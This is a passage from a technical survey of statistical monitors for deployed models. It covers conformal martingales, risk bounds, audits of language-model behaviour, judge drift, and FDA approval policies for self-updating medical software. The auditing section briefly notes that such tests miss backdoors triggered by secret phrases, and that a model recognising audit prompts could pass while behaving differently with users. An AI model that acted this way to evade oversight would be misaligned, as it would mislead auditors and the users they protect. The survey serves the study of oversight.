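share of large errors ≥ share flagged − share flagged by mistake.

The operator can see what share of cases is flagged but, without the true answers, cannot tell which flags are mistakes. Amoukou and colleagues assume that the running share of mistaken flags never rises above its level before release. Under this assumption, the usual bound on false alarms holds.

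They tested the method on four datasets by removing some kinds of cases from the training data and gradually bringing them back after release. The second models predicted the errors poorly, explaining at most 26% of the variance. Even so, the monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts that the same test would have found with true answers, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that averaged the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On US census data from different states and years, the method detected 48% of the harmful shifts and the simpler version detected 1%.

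The second model receives only the inputs, so it cannot detect a change in the right answers to familiar questions. It also reflects the first model as it was before release. If the first model later learns to handle difficult cases, the monitor will keep flagging them, and it may raise a false alarm when they become more common. If the first model starts failing on easy cases, the monitor may miss it. Continual learning can therefore break the assumption even if the inputs stay the same.

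A few true answers remove the need for this assumption. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use another model to label the remaining cases, and then correct its mistakes. At each step they estimate the risk as

η × (mean loss on unlabelled cases, using the model's labels)
+ mean true loss on labelled cases
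− η × (mean loss on the same labelled cases, using the model's labels).

For example, suppose η is 1 and the labelling model implies an error rate of 6% on both groups, but the true rate on the labelled cases is 9%. The estimate is then 6 + 9 − 6 = 9%. Even if the labelling model is poor, the estimate is correct on average because the biases in the first and last terms cancel. A good labelling model makes the estimate less noisy, which tightens the lower bound and triggers the alarm sooner. The weight η can adapt to the labelling model's quality, as long as it depends only on earlier data.

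Zhang and colleagues monitored a small question-answering language model, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. They made the questions harder from step 200, and the running risk passed its limit at step 280. Their monitor, which also used the unlabelled cases, raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a monitor that used only the labelled cases. The choice of labelling model mattered more than the method's other settings. The alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with a 3-billion-parameter model.

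These gains are modest, since even the best version took 170 steps to raise an alarm after the limit was passed, partly because the method still tracks a running average. The experiments also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would lengthen the delay. The correction removes the bias only if the labelled cases are a random sample, which they are not if the labels come from users who choose to complain.

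### Changes that do no harm

Monitors that track losses ignore harmless changes but can be slow. Conformal test martingales are often faster, because they react to any change in the pattern of errors. As in conformal prediction, each case receives a score for how far the model's answer was from the truth. The p-value of a new case is the share of scores so far, including its own, that are at least as large, with ties broken at random. If the cases are exchangeable, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and is independent of the earlier ones. The monitor multiplies its evidence by

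1 + b(p − 0.5),

where b is −1, 0 or 1. The mean of p is 0.5, so the expected factor is 1. If the errors grow, the p-values become small, and a bet with b = −1 gains. A p-value of 0.2, for example, gives a factor of 1.3. The monitor spreads its money over many sequences of such bets, and the total is an e-process for exchangeability.

Prinster and colleagues tested these martingales on the same three datasets as Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor. With the same 1% limit on false alarms, the average delays were 174, 183 and 121 steps, about a fifth to a quarter of the loss-based monitor's. With restarts, the difference was much smaller, at 149, 147 and 104 steps.

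The drawback is that exchangeability can fail harmlessly. Prinster and colleagues describe a hospital that uses a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and begins to see more young adults. The hospital doesn't need an alarm if such patients were well represented in the model's training data and their outcomes are easier to predict. But it does need one quickly if a new microbe makes sepsis more common in children.

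WATCH handles a change in the mix of inputs by weighting the old scores. If patients of a certain age have become twice as common, the scores of earlier patients of that age count twice. If only the mix of inputs has changed and the weights are right, the p-values have the same distribution as before. An alarm means either that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed or that the inputs have changed too much for the weights to correct. A second martingale tracks the inputs alone, and when it detects a change, the monitor starts estimating weights. If the main martingale raises an alarm and the second has detected nothing, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

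In tests on three datasets with a harmless shift, the model's prediction sets still contained the truth at least 90% of the time. The ordinary martingale raised alarms on all three datasets, and the weighted one raised none. On images with mild distortions, the weighted version raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the ordinary one, but missed slightly more of the harmful changes.

The guarantee against false alarms assumes correct weights, but in practice a classifier estimates them from the data. To save computing time, Prinster and colleagues also stop adding new cases to the comparison set once the weighting begins. The later p-values all depend on the same set and are no longer independent, so the theorem does not strictly cover this version.

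When a model keeps learning, the monitor can also raise an alarm because an update has made the model more accurate. The model's errors shrink, the p-values rise, and a bet with b = 1 gains. An operator could restart the monitor after each update, but would then lose the comparison with the original version. Loss-based monitors do not have this problem, since smaller losses only reduce their evidence.

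### Auditing a language model's behaviour

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that compares a model with an earlier version, because many faults, such as toxicity, can't be measured by checking replies against a correct answer. An auditor sends the same prompts to both versions, and a program scores each reply between 0 and 1. The auditor needs only the replies, so a regulator could check a certified model without access to its weights.

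The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two distributions of scores is at most a tolerance ε. Richter and colleagues define the distance as

the largest value of E[φ(old score)] − E[φ(new score)],

where φ ranges over the functions that a small neural network can represent, with all values between −q and q for some q below 1/2. If each reply is either toxic or not, this is 2q times the change in the toxicity rate. A rise from 5% to 10% then gives a distance just under 0.05 when q is close to 1/2. For scores with many values, the distance also reflects changes that leave the mean the same.

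The network learns from earlier prompts which scores the new version gives more often than the old one. For each new prompt, the test multiplies its evidence by

(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score))/e^ε.

Under the null hypothesis the numerator has a mean of at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε. The expected factor is therefore at most 1, and with an alarm threshold of 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This argument also works if the new version keeps changing during the audit, as long as each version stays within the tolerance.

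An auditor can keep running the certified version on test prompts without giving it to users, so the test is well suited to detecting slow drift that comparisons between successive Cursor checkpoints could miss.

Richter and colleagues first tested the method with the tolerance set to zero. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each along the way. Even for the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original, the test detected the change in almost 80% of runs within 2,000 prompts. It needed fewer prompts when the change was larger. When both sets of replies came from the same model, the test raised a false alarm in fewer than 5% of runs.

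A zero tolerance is too strict for a model that its developer intends to update. Richter and colleagues suggest basing the tolerance on a change that the auditor already accepts. For toxicity, they used the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, which was 0.0038. They then fine-tuned five versions of Llama 3, each on a different group of tasks unrelated to safety. All five became more toxic, and the test detected every change at this tolerance. The version trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes was more toxic than a version tuned to refuse less. The detection rate fell, as it should, when the tolerance approached each version's true distance.

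In a second case, the tolerance was the change in Llama 3's translation scores when its prompt included a few examples. The test then compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, which translates much better, and detected the difference after 100 prompts in nearly all of 32 runs. Because the test also raises an alarm for improvements like this one, someone still has to check whether the behaviour got better or worse.

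The test can't detect a change that its prompts don't trigger, such as a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase. It also needs a reliable scoring program, and Richter and colleagues note that nobody has a good one for deception or deliberate underperformance. A model that recognises the audit prompts could pass while behaving differently with users.

### When the grading model changes

Developers often use a second language model, called a judge, to grade their product's answers. If the average grade falls, either the product has become worse or the judge has become stricter. The judge may run on another company's servers and change without notice, so a team that compares today's grades with last month's may mistake a change in the judge for a change in the product. An audit that grades the old and new versions together partly avoids this problem, because a change in the judge affects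 both sets of grades.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes with anchors, which are fixed answers that people have already graded. The current judge grades a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, and a betting test checks whether the gap between its grades and the human ones has changed since the start. Changes in the product cannot affect the anchors, so a change in the gap must come from the judge. The test uses separate e-processes for stricter and more lenient grading on each criterion. Five criteria therefore need ten e-processes, and with a 5% limit on false alarms, the test raises an alarm only when one of them reaches 200.

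The main monitor runs at the same time on the product's answers. A cheap judge grades every answer, and an expensive one grades a sample to correct it, much as in Zhang and colleagues' method. Li runs a separate e-process for each criterion and topic. These separate monitors detected a mild decline that was confined to one topic and that the cheap judge could not detect, at between 21% and 43% of the cost of having the expensive judge grade everything. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the decline, even when the expensive judge graded 30% of the answers.

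If only the anchor test raises an alarm, Li concludes that the judge has changed. If the main monitor raises one, Li waits for more answers, for example 300. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the end of this period, Li attributes the change to the judge, and otherwise to the product. When only the product has changed, the probability of wrongly blaming the judge is at most the anchor test's false-alarm limit. The probability of wrongly blaming the product has no such simple bound, because a stricter judge also lowers the grades in the main monitor, and the anchor test may be too slow to detect the change in time. Li therefore recommends grading anchors often enough for their test to raise an alarm before the waiting period ends.

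Li tested the method on two real changes to the judge. When a newer Gemini model replaced the old one, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When the judge received stricter instructions, the method's verdict was right in 110 of 120 runs. On a second dataset, of text summaries, the stricter instructions lowered the grades more, and the anchor test was faster and all 240 verdicts were right.

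Li also tested what he describes as the usual industry practice, a z-test on a moving window of recent grades, repeated at the 5% level after every new observation. It raised false alarms on 75% of the streams where nothing changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change. An older change detector with a carefully chosen threshold kept false alarms within its limit, but detected the new Gemini judge in only 8% of runs.

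The product and the judge may also change at about the same time. If both tests raise an alarm within the waiting period, the method always attributes the alarms to the judge, because a changed judge's scores are not reliable evidence about the product. The method can therefore miss a real decline in the product. To find it, the team would have to regrade old and new answers with the same judge.

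## A monitor that watches a learner it also corrects

The monitors in the last section only raise alarms, and people decide how to respond. In some systems, an alarm automatically changes the learner, so a false alarm also affects the errors that the monitor receives next. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) describes an earlier system that uses a betting test to steer a model's adaptation to unlabelled data. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tested whether the guarantee against false alarms still holds in such a loop. They fixed the experimental design and the criteria for success before the first run.

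### How the loop works

Han and Qu used three pretrained forecasting models (TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5) with frozen weights. At every step, the model predicts the next 96 values of a series, such as electricity use or road traffic. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking quantities that change over time, learns to correct the forecasts. A conformal test martingale monitors the filter's errors. Each step works as follows:

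1. The filter multiplies each of the 96 predictions by a slope and adds an intercept.
2. The true values arrive. The filter squares its 96 errors, divides each by the variance it expected, and adds them up. This total is the score, and it averages 96 if the filter has judged the size of its errors correctly.
3. The monitor compares the score with the previous 250 scores. The p-value p is roughly the share of them that are higher.
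4. The monitor multiplies its evidence by ε·p^(ε − 1), where ε is between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the evidence by 5, and a p-value of 1 halves it. The monitor averages 19 such bets, each with its own ε.
5. If the average reaches 20, the monitor raises an alarm and restarts its evidence at 1. The filter then adapts faster for 50 steps.
6. Outside these recovery periods, the filter shrinks or ignores errors with extremely high scores, since a single spike is probably a fault in the data. It then updates its slopes and intercepts.

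After an alarm, the filter multiplies its uncertainty about the slopes and intercepts by four, which Han and Qu call a soft reset. It also makes its estimate of how much the slopes and intercepts drift ten times larger, and this increase fades over the 50 steps. Both changes make the corrections respond more to each new error. The filter also switches to a fixed rate of forgetting old data.

If the scores are exchangeable, the textbook version of this test has at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm. Han and Qu's version only approximates the textbook one, because it compares each score with a moving window instead of the whole record.

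### An alarm in every run

Han and Qu ran the loop on five real series without tampering with the data. They ran each series with all three models, three random seeds and three versions of the loop, for a total of 135 runs. Under the 5% bound, we would expect about 7 runs to have an alarm, but all 135 had at least one, with 18 to 1,340 alarms per run. Alarms occurred even in the version where they did not speed up the filter.

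These alarms were arguably correct, because the null hypothesis is exchangeability and electricity use, which follows daily and seasonal patterns, is not exchangeable. Han and Qu never claimed that the five series were free of change. But the operator wants to know about harmful changes and cannot identify them from an alarm that sounds on every series.

Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. When Han and Qu fed independent random scores to the same code, at most 1 run in 60 raised an alarm, so the code was not the problem. They then ran the complete loop on artificial data with a fixed pattern, independent noise and no drift. Each of the 60 runs raised between 33 and 42 alarms, the first within 67 steps. Something in the loop was causing these false alarms, but the experiment did not show which part. Changing the detector did not help either, since e-detectors applied to the p-values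 from the real series raised alarms in all 135 runs, even with a threshold of 100,000.

### How repeated alarms amplified one error

The worst damage came in the weather series. Without the monitor, the filter's errors stayed small for about 18,400 steps, then grew and peaked at step 18,536. When the monitor was used, it raised an alarm every 5 to 10 steps while the errors were growing. Each alarm restarted the 50-step recovery, so the boost, which started at tenfold, never fell below eightfold. At the peak, the squared error with TimesFM 2.5 was about 115,500, roughly twelve times the 9,800 reached without the monitor. With the other two models, the errors grew until all six runs hit the experiment's divergence limit.

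The soft reset caused the divergences. Han and Qu reproduced all six using the soft reset alone. When they used only the boost, none of nine runs diverged, and the final error was close to that of the unmonitored filter. The divergences also depended on an unrealistic feature of the experiment, which gave the filter all 96 true values immediately after each forecast. When the values arrived 96 steps later, none of the nine runs diverged, though the monitored filter still had larger errors than the unmonitored one.

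The monitor also failed at its intended task. On artificial data with known changes, the monitored filter adapted more slowly than the plain one in all three runs, and its final error was about four times as large. The useful part of the design was the protection against spikes, though it has no anytime guarantee. When Han and Qu corrupted 5% of the training signals in one of the series, the plain filter's error rose by 332%, while the error of a version with the spike protection but without the faster adaptation rose by 15%.

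### Why the scores are not exchangeable

In October 2026 Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, took the same system apart to find the cause. Part of it is that the forecasts overlap. A forecast of the next 96 values and the one made a step later share 95 of their targets. Suppose the noise is independent at every step and the monitor knows its exact size. Each score is then a sum of 96 independent terms, and consecutive scores have 95 of these terms in common. For scores k steps apart, the correlation is

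(96 − k)/96 for k < 96, and 0 from k = 96 on.

The order of the scores carries information, because scores 1 and 2 are almost equal while scores 1 and 97 are independent. If it carried none, both pairs would be related in the same way.

A high score therefore tends to be followed by more high scores, and the test multiplies its bets together. With ε = 0.5, four p-values of 0.05 in a row multiply the evidence by 25. If the scores were independent, four p-values that low would occur about once in 160,000 tries, but with this much overlap they occur a few percent of the time. An exchangeability test would have the same problem with any rolling average, such as the share of edits users kept in the past 24 hours, measured hourly.

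The learner can also break exchangeability without any overlap. On the artificial data without drift, the filter at first overestimated the noise. As its estimate improved, the same errors gave higher scores, and the average rose from about 90 to 96. This rise set off the martingale's drift alarms, although only the filter's noise estimate had changed. The alarms disappeared when Han and colleagues let the filter settle for 2,000 steps before monitoring began, instead of 500.

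The table gives the results for the textbook martingale, which keeps every earlier score and never restarts. The ranges come from repeating the test with different random tie-breaks.

| Data | Scores come from | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, no overlap | Exact knowledge of the noise | 2–3 of 60 |
| Artificial, overlap | Exact knowledge of the noise | 58–59 of 60 |
| Artificial, no overlap | A filter that has settled | 1–2 of 60 |
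| Artificial, overlap | A filter that has settled | 54–55 of 60 |
| Artificial, no overlap | A filter still learning the noise level | 60 of 60 |
| Artificial, no overlap | A filter with a fixed noise level | 1 of 60 |
| Real | The frozen model, with no filter | 45 of 45 |

In the last row, the real series raised alarms even without a learner. When Han and colleagues removed the overlap by scoring only the prediction one step ahead, 27 of 45 runs still raised an alarm. Real forecast errors also depend on each other for other reasons, and the experiments do not measure how much each cause contributes. On the weather series, the filter did seem to increase the number of alarms. With the expected size of the errors updated continuously, the frozen model's errors raised an alarm in 3 of 9 runs, and the filter's errors raised one in all 9.

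A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem. Even when Han and colleagues set the evidence threshold for an alarm at one million instead of 20, all 90 runs of the learning filter on real data raised one.

### How the remedies fared

If overlap is the problem, giving the monitor only every 96th score should help. Han and colleagues prove that this restores the guarantee when the noise is known exactly. On the real series, it reduced the runs with an alarm from 45 of 45 to 10 or 11, still well above the two expected under a 5% bound. Most of the improvement came from giving the monitor fewer scores. Alarms per score fell by only 42% with immediate feedback and 17% with delayed feedback.

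Removing the soft reset from the response to alarms worked better. Under immediate feedback, it reduced the number of divergences from 60 to 1 in 450 runs, most of which used deliberately corrupted data. The monitor still raised alarms in every clean run, but they did much less damage. The change helped little when the training signal was shifted for a long stretch, because the filter learned from the wrong values whether or not there was an alarm.

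Han and colleagues also tried a fixed cutoff, without a martingale, that shrinks or ignores large errors. Among the runs that finished, this kept the effect of isolated spikes within 5%. But it acted on 34% of steps in clean data, where the theory behind the cutoff predicts 0.1%. When the training signal froze at one value for a long stretch, the cutoff raised the error to 2.7–15 times its normal level on four of the five series.

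Another remedy is to monitor the frozen model's errors instead of the filter's, because a filter that adapts well removes the signs of a lasting change from its own errors. After an artificial shift, a detector on the frozen model's errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, and in none of the matching runs without a shift. The same detector on the filter's errors raised no alarms in either case. These results strongly support keeping a frozen copy of a learning system, although the detector still has no valid guarantee because the errors depend on one another.

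The frozen copy can also limit the damage. Han and colleagues combined the two forecasts in a weighted average and gave more weight to whichever had the smaller total error so far. If the frozen model's errors never exceed D, the largest in its training data, then

total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of the better forecaster + 8D² ln 2,

where the loss is the squared error averaged over the 96 predictions. The extra term is about 5.5D², however long the run. With delayed feedback, the mixture's error was at most 17.7% above the frozen model's, while the filter alone had up to 36 times the frozen model's error. The bound only covers losses measured against the values the system receives, so corrupted values can still mislead it.

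The filter may also not have been worth protecting, because under two realistic feedback schemes it made the forecasts worse in 29 of 30 combinations of model, series and scheme. Another correction method, ORCA, improved the forecasts on every series except weather, where the results were mixed. But its errors also triggered the textbook martingale in all 45 runs, so exchangeability can fail even when the learner performs well.

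### Monitors that allow dependence

Ville's inequality does not itself require exchangeability, so a monitor can test a null hypothesis that a changing learner can satisfy. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's bounds to a model that keeps adapting. The null hypothesis is that the average risk of the model's successive versions, each on the data it faced, stays within a tolerance of the original model's risk. The model may change in any way, but the cases must be independent, so the method does not cover overlapping forecasts.

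Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) deal with the overlap directly in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, using a method from *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021). Their null hypothesis is that the forecaster's stated probabilities are right, given the results available at the time of the forecast. For forecasts h steps ahead, they split the data into h separate sequences, each containing every hth forecast, and multiply the evidence within each. They then average the highest values the sequences have reached and raise an alarm when this average reaches e·ln(h)/α, where e is about 2.718. With α = 5%, the threshold is 135 for forecasts 12 months ahead and 248 for 96 steps ahead, instead of 20. Each sequence is also updated only once every h steps, which slows detection further.

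On inflation data from the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, the method generally raised no alarm about the simplest models. More complex ones, Bayesian vector autoregressions, were overconfident, especially during the financial crisis in the United States and the surge in euro-area inflation after the pandemic.

If a system changes in separate versions, the operator can also recalibrate the monitor for each version. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) replaced a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with a 0.5-billion-parameter one. Calibrating the new model on fresh data kept its miss rate at 8.9%, below the 10% target. Reusing the old model's scores raised it to 15.4%. The versions must still share one error budget.

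*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) allows much more general dependence. For every possible history, the developer specifies a set of probabilities that the next state may have. The null hypothesis is that the true probabilities always lie in this set. The environment may change over time and depend on its whole past. The agent may also learn, since the history includes the agent's actions.

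In their example, an agent moves along a line. When it tries to move right, the model says that it succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%. The monitor multiplies its evidence by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a slip to the left. The expected factor is highest at a success rate of 85%, where it is

0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995,

so the product is an e-process for the whole range. If wind raises the success rate to 95% and the agent keeps moving right, the evidence reaches 20 after about 67 steps.

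Kurečka and colleagues tested their monitors on 148 cases in which the true probabilities lay within the model. In every case, fewer than 5% of the 300 runs raised an alarm. In the cases with a real mismatch, their main monitor missed 5.0% of the runs in which an ideal monitor given the true probabilities raised an alarm, compared with 15.8% and 21.5% for two earlier designs.

However, somebody has to write down the sets, and the theory requires a finite number of states and actions. To monitor the weather forecasts this way, an operator would have to sort the errors into classes and give a range for how likely each class is after any history. If the ranges are too narrow, normal behaviour triggers alarms, and if they are too wide, the monitor misses harmful changes. Assuming exchangeability is attractive because it spares the operator this work.

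### Checks before an alarm may change a learner

Han and Qu recommend that anyone who claims an anytime guarantee should report how many alarms the monitor raises on clean data, and test the deployed code under a true null hypothesis. The test has to include the learner, because their code passed on independent scores but failed in every run once the filter produced the scores. The runs should be as long as the intended deployment, and there should be enough of them to bound the false-alarm rate. Sixty runs without an alarm are barely enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 5%, since 0.95^60 is about 4.6%.

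Few alarms on clean data can also mean that the monitor has stopped working. One of the bets Han and colleagues tried, with ε = 0.1, raised an alarm in 5 of 90 real runs, close to the 4.5 the bound allows. But late in each run, it had lost so much evidence that it could hardly have recovered within 960 steps of a real change. An operator should therefore also introduce a known fault late in a run and measure how long the monitor takes to detect it.

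Even a monitor that passes these tests will sometimes be wrong, so the response needs its own limit. Han and Qu point out that neither e-detectors nor adaptive conformal inference provides one. An operator can trigger the response when nothing is wrong, compare the results with those of a frozen copy, and remove any part of the response that does serious harm. The test should include many alarms in quick succession, because in the weather series the filter repeated its soft reset every few steps.

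## Medical software that updates itself

Medical software usually changes more slowly than a forecasting filter, and its manufacturer normally tests each new version against an older one before release. The choice of older version matters because a series of updates can pass every test while the software gets steadily worse.

### Bio-creep

Suppose a program detects 90% of real strokes on brain scans, so its sensitivity is 90%. The manufacturer wants to release a version that works with a new scanner. If the two versions are equally good, no test can show that the new one is better, so the manufacturer uses a non-inferiority test to try to show that it is not much worse. The null hypothesis is that the new version's sensitivity is at least 0.5 percentage points lower, and the manufacturer releases the new version if the test rejects this hypothesis.

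Now suppose the manufacturer releases 20 updates, compares each with the one before, and loses just under 0.5 points each time. The total loss is almost

20 × 0.5 = 10 points,

so sensitivity falls from 90% to about 80%. Among 1,000 stroke patients, the program now misses 200 instead of 100. None of the 20 tests made an error, since each loss was within the tolerance, so a stricter significance level would not have helped. Drug researchers call this decline bio-creep, because it can also happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last.

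Comparing every update with the original version limits the total loss to 0.5 points, but it does not protect later improvements. If earlier updates had raised sensitivity to 95%, the next one could lower it to 89.5% and still pass. To prevent this, the manufacturer has to compare each new update with every version approved so far.

### Approval policies with an error budget

In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed letting manufacturers update medical software without a new review if they followed a plan agreed in advance. It did not specify how they should test the updates. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) compares several automatic policies for approving updates, called automatic algorithmic change protocols (aACPs).

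Sensitivity is the share of sick people whom the software correctly flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it correctly clears. An update is acceptable relative to an older version if neither measure is worse by more than a margin ε and at least one is better. Requiring an improvement does not by itself prevent bio-creep. With a margin of 5 points, a manufacturer could give up 2.5 points of sensitivity to gain 1.25 points of specificity, then give up 2.5 points of specificity to gain 1.25 points of sensitivity. Each update is acceptable relative to the version just before it, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points.

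Two simple policies test each candidate at the 5% level but have no guarantee for the whole sequence. aACP-Reset compares the candidate with the last approved version, and aACP-Baseline compares it with the first.

A more careful policy, aACP-BAC, limits the bad approval count. A bad approval is the acceptance of a version that is unacceptable relative to any version approved earlier. The guarantee is

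E[number of bad approvals from step T − W to step T] ≤ α for every T,

where W is the length of a window chosen in advance. The policy works as follows:

1. The manufacturer submits a candidate and stops changing it. Only patients who arrive later count in its test, so the candidate cannot have learned from them.
2. The policy gives the candidate an error level. The levels of all the tests in the window may add up to at most α.
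3. The policy compares the candidate with the approved versions, from the oldest to the newest, and goes no further while any comparison is inconclusive.
4. It repeats this at a few planned times as data come in. It approves the candidate if all the comparisons succeed before a deadline.
5. When a test drops out of the window, its error level becomes available for new candidates.

The policy can run each comparison at the candidate's full error level instead of dividing that level among the comparisons. It approves a bad candidate only if it wrongly passes the first comparison that the candidate should fail, and the probability of that is at most that error level.

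Feng and colleagues also propose aACP-BABR, which controls bad approval and benchmark ratios. A benchmark is an approved version that the policy has found to be better than the previous benchmark, with no loss on either measure. The main guarantee is

E[bad approvals in the window] / E[1 + new benchmarks in the window] ≤ α,

and a similar bound limits the share of false benchmarks. A manufacturer that produces real improvements therefore earns a larger error budget. The denominator counts benchmarks because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two nearly equal versions.

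### What the two policies promise over time

With α = 0.2 and W = 15, aACP-BAC keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any 16 consecutive steps to at most 0.2, so the probability of at least one in a given window is at most 20%. But the bound applies to each window separately. If the manufacturer proposes an update every month, 20 years contain 15 non-overlapping windows, and the expected number of bad approvals can reach three. If every proposal were bad and each had an independent 1.25% chance of approval, the probability of at least one bad approval in 20 years would be about 95%.

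This is an anytime guarantee only if the window is unlimited. aACP-BABR is further from an anytime guarantee, because the number of bad approvals it permits grows with the number of improvements. With α = 0.2 and four new benchmarks expected in a window, it allows one expected bad approval in that window. This suits a regulator who wants the software to improve on average and can tolerate occasional setbacks. Both policies limit how often bad approvals happen, but not how much harm each one does.

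An unlimited window makes good updates harder to approve over time because the policy never recovers the error levels it has used. If a total error allowance of 20% is divided into the shrinking shares from the first section, a monthly proposal after ten years gets a level of only about 0.0014%. A sample large enough to give a good candidate an 80% chance of approval at a level of 1.25% would give it only about a 13% chance at this lower level. Restoring the 80% chance would take roughly 2.7 times as many patients. Feng and colleagues conclude that no policy of this kind can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggest that experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

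### Results in simulated approvals

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times with a margin of 5 points, α = 0.2 and W = 15. In the first, the manufacturer used the alternating-losses trick for 200 steps. In the second, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternately got worse and better. In the third, every proposal was 4 points better than the current version on both measures. The table gives the sensitivity of the last approved version for the first two simulations and the average sensitivity over the run for the third.

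| Policy | Gradual decline: final | Rise and fall: final | Large improvements: average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | Uninformative | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| aACP-Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| aACP-Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| aACP-BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| aACP-BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

aACP-Reset approved only about nine updates, but bio-creep still lowered its sensitivity and specificity by about 7 points each. The decline would probably have been faster with more data, because more of the slightly worse versions would have passed the tests. aACP-Baseline resisted the gradual decline but did badly when the quality of the proposed updates rose and fell. It made 6.3 bad approvals on average in its worst window, because a version much worse than the current one could still be close to the first one in performance.

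The policies with error budgets avoided both problems. While the patient population stayed the same, aACP-BAC never averaged more than 0.02 bad approvals in a window, a tenth of what its guarantee allows. This caution also reduced its gains from good proposals. When the proposed improvements were large, its average sensitivity was 1.8 points below aACP-Reset's and 3.7 points below that of approving everything.

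The loss in performance can be larger when updates come from retraining on more data. In a 40-step simulation of this kind, approving every update gave an average sensitivity of 92.2%, compared with 84.0% for aACP-Reset and 82.5% for aACP-BAC. Waiting for any test accounted for 8.2 points of the loss, and the stricter error control added only 1.5. By the end, all the policies that allowed updates had reached 95% to 96%, since later, larger improvements are easier to confirm.

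These results depend on a stable population. Feng and colleagues also simulated versions whose performance rose and fell over time. aACP-BAC still controlled its errors when all versions rose and fell together, but it often approved a worse version that peaked while the current one was at its low point. The final sensitivity was then 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for software that was never updated.

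### When the patient population changes

Feng's follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), allows the population to change, even in response to the software. For example, doctors might start to rely on its advice and treat patients differently. Feng assumes that the expected loss of any version in the next period is at most a known amount V higher than over a recent window. The software may also abstain and leave the case to a doctor, for a fixed penalty δ.

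The method, learning to approve (L2A), runs several approval strategies side by side. They range from always abstaining to approving almost everything. L2A excludes any version whose recent loss might be too far above δ, and combines the others according to the strategies' weights. After each period, it multiplies a strategy's weight by

exp(−λ × loss),

where λ is a learning rate, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. At λ = 1.6, the average value in the simulations, a strategy whose loss is 0.4 higher than another's loses almost half its weight relative to the other in one period.

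The guarantee is

E[average loss over T periods] ≤ δ + ε.

L2A can include risky strategies because it shifts its weight towards abstaining when they do badly. But Feng gives up the limit on bad approvals. With δ = 0.15 and ε = 0.6δ, as in the simulations, the bound on average loss is 0.24. Over 50 periods, this bound alone would allow the maximum loss, 1, in each of 12 periods and no loss in the rest. The exclusion rule makes such high losses unlikely. With V = δ, also as in the simulations, the expected loss in any one period is at most just over 2δ, or about 0.32, with a probability of at least 90%.

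The method has other drawbacks for a hospital. It abstains at random, so a difficult case is no more likely to reach a doctor than an easy one. It needs correct diagnoses for a representative sample of patients in every period. It also controls only one measure, so sensitivity could fall while specificity rises. Finally, the developer has to know V, and a sudden change in the population could exceed it.

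In four simulations, the version of L2A with 12 strategies did at least as well as the best single strategy. Repeated significance tests worked well in a stable population but poorly when the population changed after every approval. L2A abstained more often in the changing population than in the stable one.

Feng also used records of over 40,000 intensive-care patients from 2009 to 2019 to predict deaths in hospital. The loss of a model that never changed rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every quarterly update gave an average loss of 0.075, and L2A came close at about 0.08. L2A's caution brought no benefit on these records, but nobody could have known that in advance.

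The betting test that Timans and colleagues published in 2025 still limits false alarms under unknown drift, so a hospital could use it to decide when to withdraw an update. The test cannot show that a new version will do well next month, because that requires some limit on future change, such as Feng's V. The error budget in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* does not prevent bio-creep, because it does not count losses below its margin.

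### The FDA's rules on planned changes

Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to change a medical device without a new application if the change follows a plan the FDA has authorised, which the agency calls a predetermined change control plan. The FDA published an edition of its guidance for AI devices on 4 December 2024 and the current one on 18 August 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*).

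The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The August 2025 edition has the same three parts. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may be breaking the law.

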